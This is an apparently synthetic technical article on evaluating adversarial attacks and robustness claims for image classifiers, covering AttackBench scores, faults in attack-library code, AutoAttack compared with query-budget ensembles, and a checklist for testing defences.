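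Suppose the pool finds distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1 for four images that the model classifies correctly. An attack finds 0.2 for each of the first three and fails on the last. The rectangle is 1 wide and 1 high. The area under the pool's curve is the average distance, 0.325. The area under the attack's curve is 0.4, because the failure counts as 1, the width of the rectangle. The areas above the curves are 0.6 for the attack and 0.675 for the pool, so the score is 0.6/0.675, or 89%.

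That score is high for an attack that fails on one image and produces perturbations twice as large as necessary on the other three. One unusually robust image stretches the rectangle, which makes the errors on the other images look small, and failing on that image doesn't lower the score. So the score should be read together with the success rate, which AttackBench also reports. Even a score of 100% doesn't rule out a smaller perturbation that every attack in the pool missed, so "optimal" here means best among the attacks tried.

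The table shows the leading attacks and their average scores on the five CIFAR-10 models, along with the winners on ImageNet.

| Distance | Best on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN |
| L∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | targeted APGD |

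Only σ-zero has a clear lead. APGD does well under three norms, although Croce and Hein designed it for a fixed ε. No version of the Carlini–Wagner attack is among the top five under any norm, but the limit of 2,000 passes disadvantages an attack that normally restarts for each value of c. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, so its raw magnitude doesn't determine the step size, and none of the winners keeps a fixed step size.

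### Faults in the attack code

The same attack can be among the best in one library and among the worst in another. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART uses five random starts by default, while the original uses one. The extra starts use up the permitted passes before the attack has tried smaller values of ε, so ART's version might do much better with a higher limit on passes.

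The loss function may explain why two versions of APGD scored so differently on ImageNet. The original version, which uses cross-entropy by default, scored 36.2% under L2 and 39.1% under L∞. The version in the AdvLib library, which uses DLR, scored 95.9% and 97.0%. But the two versions also differ in other ways. For example, AdvLib is the only library that lets a fixed-budget attack use a separate ε for each image. On CIFAR-10 the two versions did about equally well, so cross-entropy doesn't always put APGD at such a disadvantage.

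Some attacks didn't finish at all:

- The original code for the Brendel & Bethge attack crashes unless every starting image is misclassified.
- Torchattacks' version of DeepFool can look up a class that doesn't exist, which stops the whole batch.
- Foolbox's version of FMN for L0 crashes during the projection step.

A poor default setting is harder to notice than a crash because it produces a plausible robust accuracy that is too high. In their 2025 follow-up, Cinà and colleagues point out that the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and that a certificate based on a flawed attack may be invalid. Summarising the AttackBench experiments, they report that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD performed best across both datasets.

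### AutoAttack and ensembles chosen for a query limit

No attack in AttackBench matched the pool on every image, which is a reason to use several together. In an ensemble, an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. The standard ensemble is AutoAttack, which RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses for its rankings. It runs four attacks in sequence at one fixed ε:

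- APGD with cross-entropy
- APGD with DLR
- the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation
- Square, which uses no gradients

AutoAttack needs no tuning, but users can't trade accuracy against computation. In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues published ensembles of minimum-norm attacks for limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They chose the ensembles using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others.

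The table shows how many of the 12,000 queries in the largest ensembles went to the cross-entropy and DLR versions of APGD-min. It also shows on how many of the 13 test models each ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack. "Whole curve" refers to AttackBench's score, and "usual ε" to the single distance at which AutoAttack normally runs.

| Distance | Queries with cross-entropy | Queries with DLR | Whole curve | Usual ε |
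|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 1,100 | 1,800 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 3,200 | 4,300 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

How the ensemble compares with AutoAttack depends on the norm. At the usual L2 distance, the ensemble lowered measured robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 15.5% under the ensemble and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Under L∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at its own ε, by 0.2 points on average. The ensembles were chosen for their results across the whole range of ε, so a test at one ε favours AutoAttack.

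The test over the whole curve may favour the ensembles. AutoAttack doesn't measure a distance for each image, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. Under L∞, the average scores on the 13 models were 99.6% for the ensemble and 99.2% for AutoAttack, so even a small error of this kind could matter.

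AutoAttack needs few queries on weak models. Under L∞, it used 192 queries per image on a model whose accuracy it reduced to 0%, and 6,691 on one that kept 67.8% accuracy. Each count covers only one point on the curve of accuracy against perturbation size.

Square also gives AutoAttack some protection against masked gradients. Scionis and colleagues include only gradient-based attacks in their pool, and acknowledge that it can't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients or contain non-differentiable steps.

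### Rankings that depend on ε and the norm

Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank their 20 CIFAR-10 models at ten values of ε. Under L2, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places across the range. On ImageNet under L∞, all ten models moved by at least two places. Some of these moves may be due to chance, because each test used 1,000 images and models with nearly equal accuracy can swap places on a sample of that size.

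Which of two models is more robust can depend on the size of the perturbation allowed. At an L2 distance of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model that Wang and colleagues had trained against L∞ attacks kept 70.3% accuracy, while one that Maini and colleagues had trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks kept 58.9%. At larger distances, the second model is more robust.

Scionis and colleagues rank defences without choosing an ε. They divide the area under each model's curve by the area under the curve of a hypothetical best defence, whose distance for each image is the largest measured on any of the models. The Maini model scores 60.4% on this index and the Wang model 59.5%, although they differ by more than 11 points at the usual ε.

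The index avoids an arbitrary ε, but it weights large perturbations as heavily as small ones, and its value depends on which defences are in the comparison. Someone who cares only about changes too small to notice may find the accuracy at one small ε more useful. Scionis and colleagues advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

The choice of norm can change how models rank even more than ε does. The table gives robust accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets for three models, each trained against one norm.

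| Trained against | L1, ε = 12 | L2, ε = 0.5 | L∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (Gowal and colleagues) | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| L1 (Jiang and colleagues) | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| L0 (Zhong and colleagues) | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0% |

Of the 20 models on the index, the Gowal model ranks first under L∞, but 16th under L2, 14th under L1 and 13th under L0. The Zhong model ranks first under L0 and third from last under L∞. A claim that a model is "robust" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the norm.

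### Checking a robustness claim

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed set of attacks is enough, because a good attack has to suit the particular defence. A standard procedure can still catch the common errors described here:

1. Remove the distance limit and confirm that accuracy falls to zero. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 1 does this. If some accuracy remains, repair the attack before interpreting any other result. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of one speech defence because attacks on it often failed without any limit. Their own attack always succeeded, and the defence had raised the median L∞ distortion only from 41 to 46 on a 16-bit scale.

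2. Use at least two losses, such as cross-entropy and the margin or DLR, and make sure that they really differ. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *LP-BFGS Attack*, offer three losses for an attack that changes a limited number of pixels: cross-entropy, a margin between logits and a margin between log-probabilities. The softmax's denominator cancels in the last of these, so the two margins are identical apart from rounding, and trying all three tests only two losses.

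3. Search for c separately for each image, or use an attack that adjusts its radius or weight as it runs. Then increase the number of steps until the result stops improving. For the networks trained to disagree, this took 250 iterations instead of ten.

4. Include an attack that doesn't depend on the gradient at a single point, such as Square or one that averages gradients over random perturbations. Otherwise a defence like k-Winners-Take-All can look robust under every loss.

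5. Repeat the test under more than one norm, including a sparse one (L0 or L1). RobustBench's standard rankings cover only L2 and L∞.

6. For each image, keep the smallest distance that any of the attacks found, and plot robust accuracy against ε. For attacks run separately at each ε, also check that accuracy never rises as ε grows.

The full procedure takes many queries, but a short run is sometimes enough to reject a model because further queries can only lower a measured curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is below an older model's after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues recommend discarding the new model. This comparison holds only for the attacks in the ensemble, since a stronger attack could still lower the older model's curve.
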